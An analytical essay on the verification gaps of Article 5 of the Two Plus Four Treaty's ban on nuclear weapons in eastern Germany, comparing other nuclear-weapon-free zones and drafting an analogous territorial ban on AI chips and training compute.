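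Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the US House intelligence committee, was harsher in *THE SS-23 ISSUE* (1990), arguing that the United States would have remained "totally in the dark" without the political changes in Eastern Europe. Hyde had long doubted that arms control could be verified and was writing to influence the debate on the next treaty. But the Los Angeles Times reporters also thought the missiles might have stayed hidden indefinitely if the old governments had survived.

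The last East German SS-23 was destroyed on 14 November 1991, a year later than planned. American diplomats also secured the destruction of the parts that would have let the transferred missiles carry nuclear warheads. Those parts suggest that the missiles' conventional role depended on equipment and orders, as it does for the dual-capable aircraft that Article 5 permits.

Article 5 bans every nuclear weapon in the area regardless of its owner, so it lacks the loophole that Moscow used. The case also suggests that the host state's openness mattered more than sensor quality. Several Western services had watched East Germany intensively for decades, but the missiles came to light only after its political system had changed. Since unification the territory has had a free press, an elected opposition and courts, so such a secret would be harder to keep there.

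### The dispute over Rostock

The clearest public dispute over Article 5 in recent years has been about the staff of a naval headquarters in Rostock, a port in the former East Germany. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, opened the headquarters on 21 October 2024 to coordinate allied naval activity in the Baltic Sea. A German admiral commands it, and officers from other NATO countries serve on its staff.

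Russia's foreign ministry summoned the German ambassador the next day. It argued that the headquarters was in effect a NATO facility, and that putting foreign military personnel there broke the ban on stationing foreign armed forces in the east. The German government replied that the headquarters belonged to the German navy, was formed from an existing German staff and was under German command. In its view, a few foreign officers working in a German headquarters were not foreign armed forces, and Article 5 explicitly allows German units assigned to NATO to be in the east.

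The Bundestag's research service supported the German reading, since staff officers at their desks do not meet its definition of "armed forces".

Germany has the better argument on the text, but Russia's is not absurd, because the foreign officers' posts are lasting and the word "stationed" fits them more easily than it would fit a visiting exercise. The agreed minute of 1990 does not settle the matter, because it leaves only the word "deployed" to Germany's judgement. Article 5 also sets no number at which individual officers become a force, so Germany's position would weaken at some undefined point if its allies kept adding staff, guards and communications units.

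Neither side disputed the main facts. Pistorius had opened the headquarters in front of journalists, so Russia did not need inspectors to discover it. An inspectorate could have counted the foreign staff, but the two governments would still have disagreed about what the treaty meant. A joint commission or court, which the treaty lacks, would have been more useful.

### Russia's complaints in 2026

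In 2026 Russian officials turned to nuclear matters in statements carried by Russian state media. These reports are good evidence of what Moscow alleges, but not of whether the allegations are true.

In June, Теляшев's *Небензя обвинил Берлин в нарушении договора о воссоединении Германии* reported that Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, Vasily Nebenzya, had accused Germany of rearming and becoming a threat, whereas the 1990 treaty had implied that it would be a peaceful state. The accusation was general and concerned the pledge in Article 2 that only peace will come from German soil. Nebenzya did not claim that Germany had exceeded the treaty's limit on its armed forces or put nuclear weapons in the east.

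In July, Russia's ambassador in Berlin, Sergei Nechaev, objected more specifically to joint exercises with France that he said included practice in delivering nuclear weapons and refuelling French aircraft, according to Куницына (2026), in *Посольство России в Берлине обеспокоено ядерными учениями Германии и Франции*. He asked why Germany needed such exercises if it had renounced nuclear weapons. He also complained of undisclosed understandings between Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on a wider nuclear dialogue.

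He returned to the subject in Kiel on 13 November. *Разговоры об участии ФРГ в ядерных миссиях беспокоят Россию, заявил посол* (РИА Новости, 2026) reports him as saying that German aircraft might take part in nuclear missions, and that the Two Plus Four Treaty and other agreements forbid Germany to produce, possess or use nuclear weapons. The treaty's terms are slightly different. In Article 3, Germany renounces making, possessing and controlling nuclear weapons. Germany does none of these by refuelling a French aircraft, provided that France keeps its weapons and alone decides on their use.

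In these three reports, neither ambassador alleged that nuclear weapons were in eastern Germany or named an exercise site there. Article 5 does not restrict French aircraft in western Germany or German crews in France. It would apply if French nuclear-capable aircraft landed at an eastern base, because they would be both foreign forces and possible nuclear carriers.

Russia's silence about warheads in eastern Germany is useful evidence that the ban has held. Russia has capable intelligence services and a strong interest in embarrassing Germany, and its officials protested loudly about staff officers in Rostock. If they had good evidence of warheads, they would probably have used it. They might have kept quiet to protect a source, but that is less likely to explain three decades of silence through changing relations.

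### How much the record can prove

The available evidence is much stronger against lasting nuclear bases than against short visits. American soldiers guard and maintain any US bombs kept in an allied country, and the bombs need secure vaults, regular inspections and aircraft crews trained to use them. All of this would be difficult to hide at a German base for years. Because Article 5 also bans foreign troops, the soldiers' presence would itself be a violation, and outsiders can look for soldiers more easily than for a warhead. An aircraft that stopped for one night with a bomb on board would leave far fewer traces.

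Even for lasting bases, it matters how likely a violation was in the first place. Call this probability *p*, and let *d* be the chance that a violation would have become known by now. If nothing has become known, the remaining probability of a secret violation is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose a secret base would have had an 80 per cent chance of being discovered, and none was. If the chance of a violation was 50 per cent at the start, it would now be about 17 per cent. If it was only 2 per cent at the start, it would now be about 0.4 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much of the confidence in the German zone may come from weak motives to cheat. A ban on AI chips in a place where companies badly wanted them would start with a much higher chance of a violation, so it would need better checking to earn the same confidence.

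NATO seems to have had little reason to put nuclear weapons in eastern Germany. In 1991 and 1992 the United States withdrew all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range land-based missiles from Europe. That left 400 to 600 aircraft bombs by Richter's figures, about 10 to 15 per cent of the warheads the Natural Resources Defense Council had counted in Europe in May 1990. Moving some of these bombs east would have added little to the reach of NATO's aircraft and put them closer to Russian missiles.

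Poland offers a rough comparison. It joined NATO in 1999, and no treaty provision like Article 5 bans allied nuclear weapons from its territory. NATO had told Russia in 1997 that it had "no intention, no plan and no reason" to station them in new member states, but this was a political statement it could revise. NATO still put no nuclear weapons in Poland for more than two decades after it joined, so eastern Germany might well have stayed free of them without Article 5.

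The ban still has some value, because it turned a preference that NATO could have changed into a legal duty and gave Russia a text to cite when it objected. But it has probably never had to stop an ally that seriously wanted to move nuclear weapons into the area. Closer nuclear cooperation between France and Germany could change that, for example if the two governments wanted French nuclear-capable aircraft to use an eastern airfield.

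## How do other territorial weapons bans check compliance?

Most other treaties that ban nuclear weapons from a territory include a procedure for checking compliance, while Article 5 has none. But those procedures mainly serve to detect a country building its own bomb. They are much less suited to finding a warhead that a friendly nuclear power has brought in, which is the most likely way for one to reach eastern Germany.

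### The United Nations definition

The UN General Assembly defined the term "nuclear-weapon-free zone" on 11 December 1975. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive study of the question of nuclear-weapon-free zones* (1975), passed by 82 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions. The definition, which appears in the United Nations' *Overview of Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zones*, has four parts:

- A group of states sets up the zone freely, by treaty or convention.
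- The treaty defines the total absence of nuclear weapons and how to draw the zone's boundary.
- An international system of verification and control guarantees compliance.
- The General Assembly recognises the zone.

Eastern Germany has a treaty and a clear boundary but no verification system, so it does not meet the definition of a nuclear-weapon-free zone. It is also doubtful that the treaty qualifies. Six states signed it, but the zone covers part of only one of them, and much of the pressure for the zone came from Moscow. UN guidelines from 1999 recommend that the initiative for a zone come exclusively from states in the region.

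The General Assembly has not recognised the zone either. The UN overview lists five regional zones, in Latin America, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia, and separately lists treaties on Antarctica, outer space, the Moon and the seabed. Eastern Germany is on neither list, so Geiger uses the term "nuclear-weapon-free zone" in a looser sense.

The UN has applied its definition of a nuclear-weapon-free zone flexibly. The General Assembly recognised Mongolia's nuclear-weapon-free status in 2000, although Mongolia is a single state and had declared that status in 1992 without a regional treaty. Austria banned nuclear weapons by constitutional law in 1999. In a reply printed in the UN's *Comprehensive study of the question of nuclear-weapon-free zones in all its aspects* (2025), its government argued that Austria had in effect met the key legal requirements ever since, though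 it had chosen not to seek recognition.

The definition also predates most of the experience with nuclear-weapon-free zones. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out in *Opening Remarks at Side Event* (2026) that only one zone existed when the UN made its first full study in the 1970s. The requirement for international verification is therefore based in good part on a single example, the Latin American zone. A group of experts is now preparing the second full study.

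### Latin America's treaty and its agency

Brazil proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America in 1962, and the idea gained support after the Cuban missile crisis that October. The Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba with the Cuban government's consent, so the negotiators had in mind a danger much like the one in Article 5, that a nuclear power would move its own weapons into a country willing to host them. The resulting Treaty of Tlatelolco opened for signature in 1967 and now has 33 parties.

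Article 1 of the amended *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (OPANAL, 2002) requires each party to prevent the "receipt, storage, installation, deployment and any form of possession" of nuclear weapons on its territory, whoever owns them. This wording leaves fewer gaps than the German treaty's "stationed" and "deployed". The Latin American treaty is weaker on carriers, because its definition of a nuclear weapon excludes any missile or aircraft that can be separated from the explosive device, so a foreign bomber without its bombs could lawfully use a base in Mexico but not one in eastern Germany.

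The treaty set up an agency in Mexico City, OPANAL, to supervise compliance. Every six months, each party must report to OPANAL and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nothing forbidden has happened on its territory. Some national bureaucracies found this difficult, and in 2018 OPANAL introduced a voluntary standard form. A government hiding warheads would presumably file false reports, but the reports still have some use because repeated written lies would make it harder for that government to claim a misunderstanding later.

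A party with a suspicion can take it further:

1. It asks OPANAL's secretary general to seek an explanation from the other government. The agency's council, which has five elected members, must authorise the request.
2. The council may ask the IAEA to consider a special inspection.
3. The General Conference, in which all parties sit, can make recommendations to a party that is not complying.
4. If the violation might endanger peace and security, the conference reports it to the UN Security Council, the General Assembly and the Organization of American States.

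Either side can refuse to take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, since the court needs the consent of both.

The original treaty had a stronger second step, which required OPANAL's council to arrange an inspection itself if one party suspected another. Amendments of 1992, reproduced in the Dutch treaty series *Tractatenblad van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden*, replaced that article and gave the IAEA sole power to carry out special inspections. The parties gained experienced inspectors but lost the right to an inspection on demand. There is no public record of a special inspection under either version.

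Tlatelolco also binds nuclear-armed states, which promise in a protocol not to contribute to violations of the treaty and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its parties. According to NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty*, Britain was the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to ratify the protocol, in 1969, and the Soviet Union was the last, in 1979. These promises matter because a country can receive a foreign warhead only if the warhead's owner sends it. The German treaty achieves something similar by binding the United States, Britain, France and Russia directly.

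### What IAEA safeguards measure

The IAEA's routine checks, called safeguards, are a form of accounting. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has at each civilian site. Inspectors then count fuel assemblies, measure their radiation, take samples and compare the results with the books. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. The basic sum for a site is

material missing = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

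Suppose a country starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium in used reactor fuel, receives 20 kg and ships out 30 kg. Inspectors should find 490 kg at the end. If they find only 482 kg, 8 kg is missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a first bomb. Measurements have errors, so inspectors expect a small difference even when nobody has cheated.

Now suppose that an ally flies a bomb containing 4 kg of plutonium to an air base in the same country. The country does not record the plutonium as a receipt, and the inspectors do not count it in the closing stock, so they still find 490 kg and the sum is still zero. More accurate measurements would not change this, because the bomb was never part of the account.

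In Germany, for example, the IAEA has applied safeguards since the 1970s, and throughout that time the United States has kept nuclear bombs in the west of the country. The bombs come from a military stock that Germany's nuclear material accounts don't cover.

Since 1997 the IAEA has offered states an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit more places and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The protocol makes the IAEA much better at finding secret plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, because such plants leave traces. A sealed warhead in a vault leaves very few, and inspectors would need a reason to visit that particular vault.

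Article 12 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco includes nuclear "weapons introduced from abroad" among the things the control system should check. Routine accounting cannot find such weapons, so checking for them depends on a special inspection, which requires a good tip. The host country can also refuse. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, whose government refused and announced within weeks that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main global agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

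Some proposals for an AI inspectorate are modelled on the IAEA. If such a body audited only the chips that a host had declared, it would have the same weakness, because an undeclared data centre would not cause a discrepancy in the declared inventory.

### Southeast Asia and Central Asia

The Treaty of Bangkok, signed in 1995, bars its Southeast Asian parties from making, acquiring, possessing or controlling nuclear weapons anywhere, and from letting another state station them on their territory. The parties accept IAEA safeguards and can ask one another for clarification. If the answer is unsatisfactory, they can request a fact-finding mission to the other country. Such a mission is closer to an inspection on demand than anything in the current Latin American treaty, but no party is known to have requested one.

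By mid-2025, three decades after the Bangkok Treaty, none of the nuclear powers had signed its protocol. In their reply to the United Nations, the Southeast Asian governments attributed this to reservations by France, Russia and Britain. One long-standing difficulty is the size of the zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles out to sea and includes some of the world's busiest shipping routes. The German negotiators avoided this kind of problem by choosing an area that everyone already treated as a unit.

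The five Central Asian states signed their treaty in 2006. It requires each of them to accept the IAEA's additional protocol but creates no permanent agency, and the parties discuss compliance at consultative meetings. The main dispute has been about Russia's weapons. Three of the five states belong to a military alliance with Russia, and the treaty preserves rights and duties under earlier agreements. American, British and French officials worried that Russia might rely on this clause to bring nuclear weapons into the zone in a crisis. The IAEA's accounts of nuclear material would not show whether Russia had done so.

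### Antarctica and the seabed

The Antarctic Treaty, the oldest of these treaties, has the strongest inspection rights. Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it in 1959. It bans all military measures south of 60 degrees south, including bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though military personnel may support scientific work. It also bans all nuclear explosions.

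Under Article VII of the *Antarctic Treaty*, observers have "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas". They may inspect every station and its equipment, as well as ships and aircraft loading or unloading in Antarctica. States may also observe from the air. They do not have to state a suspicion before inspecting. They must tell one another in advance about expeditions and stations.

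Each government with the right to inspect appoints its own citizens as observers, rather than relying on staff from a central body, and gives their names to the other governments with that right. The original twelve countries have the right permanently. A country that joined later has it only while it does substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station. East Germany printed this rule in its law gazette, *Gesetzblatt GBl DDR Teil 2 1975 Seite 073* (1975), after joining.

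Governments have used these rights regularly since 1963. American teams visited Soviet stations several times during the Cold War and found no weapons. Inspections were easier to accept because the stations were few and isolated, and neither superpower had much military use for Antarctica. The inspectors also didn't have to enter anyone's undisputed territory, since the treaty set aside existing claims to the continent without settling them. In 1990, the same right in eastern Germany would have let Soviet officers enter any German barracks there, which would have been hard to ask of a country just recovering full sovereignty. With AI, the companies that own data centres would also have commercial secrets to protect.

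The Seabed Treaty of 1971 depends much more on states watching one another from a distance. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the sea floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. President Nixon had hoped such a ban would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", according to the history in *Seabed Treaty (1971)*.

Under the Seabed Treaty, any party may observe other parties' activities on the seabed, provided it does not interfere. If it has reasonable doubts, it must first consult the state responsible. According to NTI's *Seabed Treaty*, the two can then agree on further checks, including an inspection, and the state that began the process sends a report to the other parties. If nobody knows who owns a suspicious object, Article III of the *Seabed Treaty* requires the state that found it to make inquiries. That state may then inspect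 the object after inviting countries in the region to take part. If serious doubts remain, it can take the matter to the Security Council.

There is no public record of anyone starting the Seabed Treaty's procedure for suspected violations, but that is weak evidence that it would work. Submarines can carry nuclear missiles and keep moving, so countries had little military reason to put fixed launchers on the sea floor. They have probably had similarly little reason to put nuclear weapons in eastern Germany. Still, the Seabed Treaty at least has a procedure, whereas a country with doubts about eastern Germany can only protest or raise the matter in a general forum such as the UN.

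| Zone | What the treaty bans there | Who may inspect | What happens after a complaint | Have states used inspections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Germany | Foreign forces, nuclear weapons and their carriers | Nobody | No set procedure | No right to inspect |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Nuclear weapons, whoever owns them | IAEA | Request for information, possible special inspection, report to the UN | Routine safeguards, yes; no known special inspection |
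| Southeast Asia | Nuclear weapons, whoever owns them | IAEA; fact-finding missions on request | Clarification, then a mission | Routine safeguards, yes; no known mission |
| Central Asia | Nuclear weapons, whoever owns them | IAEA | Consultative meeting of the five states | Routine safeguards, yes |
| Antarctica | All military measures and nuclear explosions | Observers from any consultative party | Consultation; the International Court of Justice if all sides agree | Yes, regularly since 1963 |
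| Seabed | Fixed nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction | Any party may observe; inspection usually by agreement | Consultation, further checks, Security Council | No known formal inspection |

### Ships and aircraft passing through

Warships and aircraft can also carry warheads, and most zone treaties let the host country decide whether to admit those ships and planes. The South Pacific, Southeast Asian (Bangkok), African and Central Asian treaties all state this explicitly. A party to the Bangkok treaty may not transport nuclear weapons itself, but it can allow a foreign warship into port without asking what is on board.

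Tlatelolco has no clause on the transit of nuclear weapons. Its definition of territory includes the territorial sea and airspace, and its ban on "any form of possession" could cover a bomb on a visiting ship, but the negotiators left the question to each government. The United States declared when it joined the protocol that parties to the treaty could grant or refuse transit as they wished. The Soviet Union held that allowing transit would contradict the treaty's aims. Both countries remained parties to the protocol without settling the matter.

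The restrictions are looser still at sea. The Antarctic Treaty does not affect rights on the high seas, so a nuclear-armed submarine can pass through the zone. The Seabed Treaty applies to weapons fixed to the sea floor, and the United States has long held that a submarine resting on the bottom counts as a ship and so is not covered.

New Zealand took a stricter approach. In 1985 its government refused a visit by an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, because the United States would neither confirm nor deny that its ships carried nuclear weapons. The United States suspended its defence commitment to New Zealand the following year. A 1987 law lets the prime minister approve a warship's visit only if satisfied that it has no nuclear weapon on board. The prime minister can rely on the government's own information about the ship, so the ban is workable without inspections.

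The Falklands War shows how little outsiders may learn about weapons at sea. Britain sent warships to the South Atlantic in 1982 after Argentina invaded the islands. In 2003 the British defence ministry acknowledged that some of them had carried nuclear depth charges, which are anti-submarine weapons. It maintained that these ships had not entered the territorial waters of the Falklands or of any South American country, and that Britain had therefore kept its promises under Tlatelolco. That may well be right, but other governments could not have checked it during the war and waited 21 years for the official account.

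Article 5 is somewhat stricter on paper than the regional treaties. Germany also decides for itself whether a brief visit counts as deployment, but it must consider the other parties' security interests, whereas a host under the regional treaties can decide simply by exercising its sovereign rights. In both cases, outsiders depend on the host to learn what a visiting aircraft or ship was carrying, and the IAEA does not inspect it.

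### Promises that a state can take back

NATO made a different type of promise about nuclear weapons in new member states in the Founding Act, which it signed with Russia in May 1997. The promise also covers storage sites, whether new or converted. This was useful to Russia because storage sites take time to build, and satellites can often see the work.

The Founding Act is legally weaker than Article 5 because it is a political commitment that NATO can revise. Neither gives Russia inspection rights, and their practical results have so far been much the same.

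A national constitution is harder to change, but one state can still change it alone. In February 2022 Belarus removed from its constitution the aim of keeping its territory free of nuclear weapons. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, announced in June 2023 that the first Russian warheads had arrived in Belarus.

Lithuania is now considering removing the nuclear weapons ban from its constitution. Article 137 prohibits weapons of mass destruction and foreign military bases on Lithuanian territory. The speaker of parliament, Juozas Olekas, said the country adopted the rule while under occupation, partly to help get the occupying army out, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian committee backs removing nuclear weapons ban from Constitution* (2026). The German ban was also tied to the departure of Soviet troops, but Lithuania wanted its ban as protection against Moscow, which had sought the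 German one to protect itself from NATO.

The parliament voted 89 to 11 on 7 July 2026 to consider the repeal. Olekas argued that no other NATO country constitutionally bans receiving allied nuclear weapons in a crisis, and that Finland had lifted its own restrictions in June, according to BNS's *Seime* (2026). The amendment needs 94 of 141 votes in each of two ballots at least three months apart. It passed the first on 6 October by 106 to 18, with six abstentions. The second is due on 12 January 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian parliament backs lifting constitutional ban on weapons of mass destruction* (2026), so the ban is still in force.

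Remigijus Žemaitaitis, who leads the Nemunas Dawn party, called the change unnecessary. He argued that nuclear-armed allies could bring in weapons despite the ban if they needed them to defend Lithuania, and that Russia and Belarus would exploit the repeal for propaganda. He also said that only a referendum could change the article. Another lawmaker, Ignas Vėgėlė, asked why the amendment would also remove the ban on foreign bases, as Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian lawmakers advance bid to remove constitutional weapons ban* (2026) reported.

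Lithuania's constitutional ban on bases has not prevented a continuous American military presence. Almost 1,000 American soldiers have been in the country since 2019, in units that replace one another every few months, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Warns Lithuania Lifting Nuclear Arms Ban Risks Escalation* (2026). If allies tried the same arrangement in eastern Germany, Russia could cite a treaty to object that the troops were in effect stationed there. Russia has no such right over Lithuania's constitution, and the Kremlin's spokesman could only warn of "escalating tensions".

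Leaving a treaty does not always take much longer than changing a national ban. Under Tlatelolco, a government can withdraw on three months' notice if it believes its supreme interests are at stake. The Seabed Treaty, printed in East Germany's law gazette (*Gesetzblatt GBl DDR Teil 1 1972 Seite 147*, 1972), has a similar rule. Lithuania's constitution also requires a three-month wait between the two votes needed to amend it. Article 5 has no exit clause, so by this measure the German ban is more durable than treaties with far better provisions for checking compliance.

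A public repeal or withdrawal also gives outsiders some warning. Belarus changed its constitution about 16 months before Putin announced the arrival of the warheads, and Lithuania will have debated its ban for six months by the final vote. Other governments can use that time to protest, negotiate or watch likely storage sites more closely. A host that kept the ban in place but secretly broke it would give them no such warning.

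## What would an AI ban written on the same pattern say?

Article 5(3) of the German treaty bans "nuclear weapons or their carriers" without defining either term. The negotiators didn't need definitions because they all knew what a warhead was, and because a single one in the east would break the rule. AI has no such obvious object to ban, so anyone drafting a similar clause would have to decide what to ban and how much of it.

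### An equivalent for the warhead

The most literal translation treats the trained model as the weapon and the data centre as its carrier. A model's weights hold the dangerous capability but do nothing until chips run them, much as a warhead needs a missile or an aircraft to deliver it. Such a clause would ban storing or running the weights of listed models in the territory. It would miss new models until someone listed them, and it would also miss any copy that nobody reported.

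The carriers, in this case the servers that run a model, would also be harder to single out than in 1990. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. A small group of commercial servers could run even a top open model, which anyone may download and whose weights total about one terabyte. Most such servers do harmless work.

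Other writers focus on chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium", since both are physical, hard to make and decisive for the final product. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) compares training with uranium enrichment, but points out that a chip corresponds to the centrifuge that enriches the uranium, not to the uranium itself.

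If chips are like centrifuges, a large data centre is more like a weapons factory than a missile base, and Article 5 is the wrong part of the treaty to copy for it. Germany's promise not to make nuclear weapons is in Article 3 and covers the whole country, while Article 5 limits where finished weapons may be kept. A territorial ban on training would stop companies from making large models there, but not from bringing in models trained elsewhere.

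A ban on chips would restrict both making and running models, so it is the better main rule. It would still miss small clusters, stored copies of weights and the use of models over a network. Adapting the other terms of Article 5(3) to AI would leave similar gaps.

| Term in Article 5(3) | Closest AI equivalent | Where the translation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Weights of a listed model | Copies cost almost nothing, and no list can include models that do not exist yet |
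| Carrier | A cluster of AI chips | The same cluster can run a harmless model or a dangerous one |
| Foreign armed forces | Foreign operators of data centres | The host's own companies could do the same work |
| Stationed | Installed with power and cooling; for weights, stored | Users of the chips can be anywhere |
| Deployed | Brought into the territory, even briefly | Weights can arrive over a network |
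| Designated for a conventional role | Designated for inference | An operator can change the role by loading other software |

### Limits in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip.) Four of the proposals give numerical limits. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. MIRI is a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The other three are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues,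 and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Monitors or licenses training above | Limits on the speed of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Licence above 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, ban above 10<sup>19</sup> |
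| *Keep the Future Human* | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Licence above 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, ban above 10<sup>20</sup> |

One H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for clusters of more than about 100 H100s and ban clusters of more than about 10,000. Aguirre's limits are ten times higher.

The compute limits in the proposed training bans differ by a factor of 1,000. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can say in advance what scale of training produces a dangerous model. In August 2025, their limit was already slightly below the scale of near-leading models, and they counted 50 to 100 existing models above it. All four proposals are meant for the whole world. For a single territory, 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP might be enough if other governments wanted to keep out only the largest training projects.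 A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would exclude many more developers, who could do the same training across the border.

The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is based on how long training would take. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, so prohibited training on an unmonitored cluster would be impractically slow. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the threshold by accident.

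Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second or work together on a task. Otherwise an owner could evade the limit by dividing 1,000 chips into groups of 16 in neighbouring rooms. They also limit a cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. A one-terabyte model fits into that, so a limit designed to prevent large-scale training would let somebody run one of the largest open models in a single room.

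People can also improve an existing model with much less compute than it took to make. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on further training, which would apply to every model that predates the agreement. The larger model in *Thomson* (2026) took about 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training, or 88,000 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip. A thousand of those chips could do the work in under four days. This training used more than four times the compute that the draft would allow, but less than a twentieth of the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act applies its stricter rules.

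### Why a fixed number loses force

These limits use compute as a stand-in for capability. The stand-in gets worse every year because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training. Suppose a capability takes *C* FLOP today, and better methods divide that amount by *r* each year. The number of years until it falls to a limit *L* is

*t* = log(*C*/*L*) / log *r*.

The result depends heavily on *r*, for which Barnett reports estimates from 3 to 60.

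| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Time for a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP capability to reach 10<sup>24</sup> | Time for a training run on 10,000 chips to fit on 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 5.9 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 2.8 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 19 months |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) assumes that the computing power needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar rate from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware, though this is evidence about running models more than training them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computing power needed falls several-fold each year, possibly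 tenfold or more.

The factor of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which averages the trends measured at several levels of capability using subjective weights, so it is less certain than the lower figures. Even the slowest rate would make a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP ten times weaker in just over two years.

Treaty drafts address this by making the limit easy to change. An early draft in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set the initial ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and required a review in Geneva at least once a year. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of a technical body could lower a limit immediately for 30 days. Keeping it lower would then require approval from a council that at first consists of the United States and China. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want quick revisions, but they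 admit that revising quickly does not help experts choose the new number. Each reduction also has a drawback, because it brings smaller installations and more owners under the ban.

Article 5 has no amendment procedure and has not needed one, because what counts as a nuclear warhead has not changed since 1990. An AI clause without an amendment procedure could stay in force for decades after it had stopped restraining anything important. To slow the erosion, Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods worldwide. A host state could restrict research only in its own territory, where methods published abroad would still reduce the compute needed.

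### A model clause

An illustrative AI clause could keep the structure of Article 5(3), including its exception for dual-capable systems, and borrow Scher and colleagues' figures:

> (1) From [date], nobody will station or deploy AI chips in the Area in a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents.
>
> (2) This does not apply to clusters that in the Area are equipped for inference and designated only for it, and that the host state has declared to the other Parties.
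>
> (3) Nobody will train a model in the Area with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or further train an existing model there with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.
>
> (4) Nobody will store or run in the Area the weights of a model on the agreed list.
>
> *Agreed minute:* The government of the host state will decide any questions about the word "deploy" in a reasonable and responsible way, taking into account the security interests of each Party. The Parties will review the figures and the list every year.

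The German text has no equivalent of the duty to declare clusters or the yearly review. It does, in effect, have an equivalent of the word "nobody", because Article 5 also leaves open who has to refrain.

Paragraph 2 would weaken the ban a great deal, because a host could keep 100,000 chips in the territory as long as it designated them for inference. Without this exception, however, hospitals, universities and companies would have to rent almost all their serious computing abroad. Paragraph 4 serves the same purpose as the outright ban on warheads in Article 5, since it would still apply if someone misused a permitted cluster. Outsiders would find compliance with this paragraph the hardest to check.

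### Hard cases

Suppose a shipment of 1,000 chips spends two days in a port in the Area on its way to another country. The chips have no power, so they cannot compute, and two days is hardly long enough to count as stationing. Under the minute, the host would decide whether the stop counts as deployment. The main danger is that some of the chips never leave. A reasonable host could allow sealed shipments to pass through if they left within a fixed time and it told the other parties beforehand.

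Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice of every transfer of chips, and approval from the technical body their treaty would create. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires the same notice but only lets inspectors watch the transfer. Both drafts count broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so an owner could not explain missing chips by saying they had failed.

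A foreign-owned data centre is an easier case. Under Article 5, the rule for conventional forces depends on their nationality. Applying the same test to chips would be a mistake, because a foreign company could escape the ban by selling its data centre to a local subsidiary without moving any machines. The model clause therefore covers every owner. The host country can also enforce it against a private company under its own law, which it could not do against an ally's army.

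Chips designated for inference raise the same problem as dual-capable aircraft. The word "equipped" can refer to hardware. Large-scale training usually needs many chips that constantly exchange results, whereas copies of a finished model can run on separate small groups of chips. The draft from If Anyone Builds It would therefore allow limits on the bandwidth between chips, and a technician could check the cables. But "designated" refers only to the operator's intent, and new software can change a cluster's use much faster than an air force can retrain a squadron.

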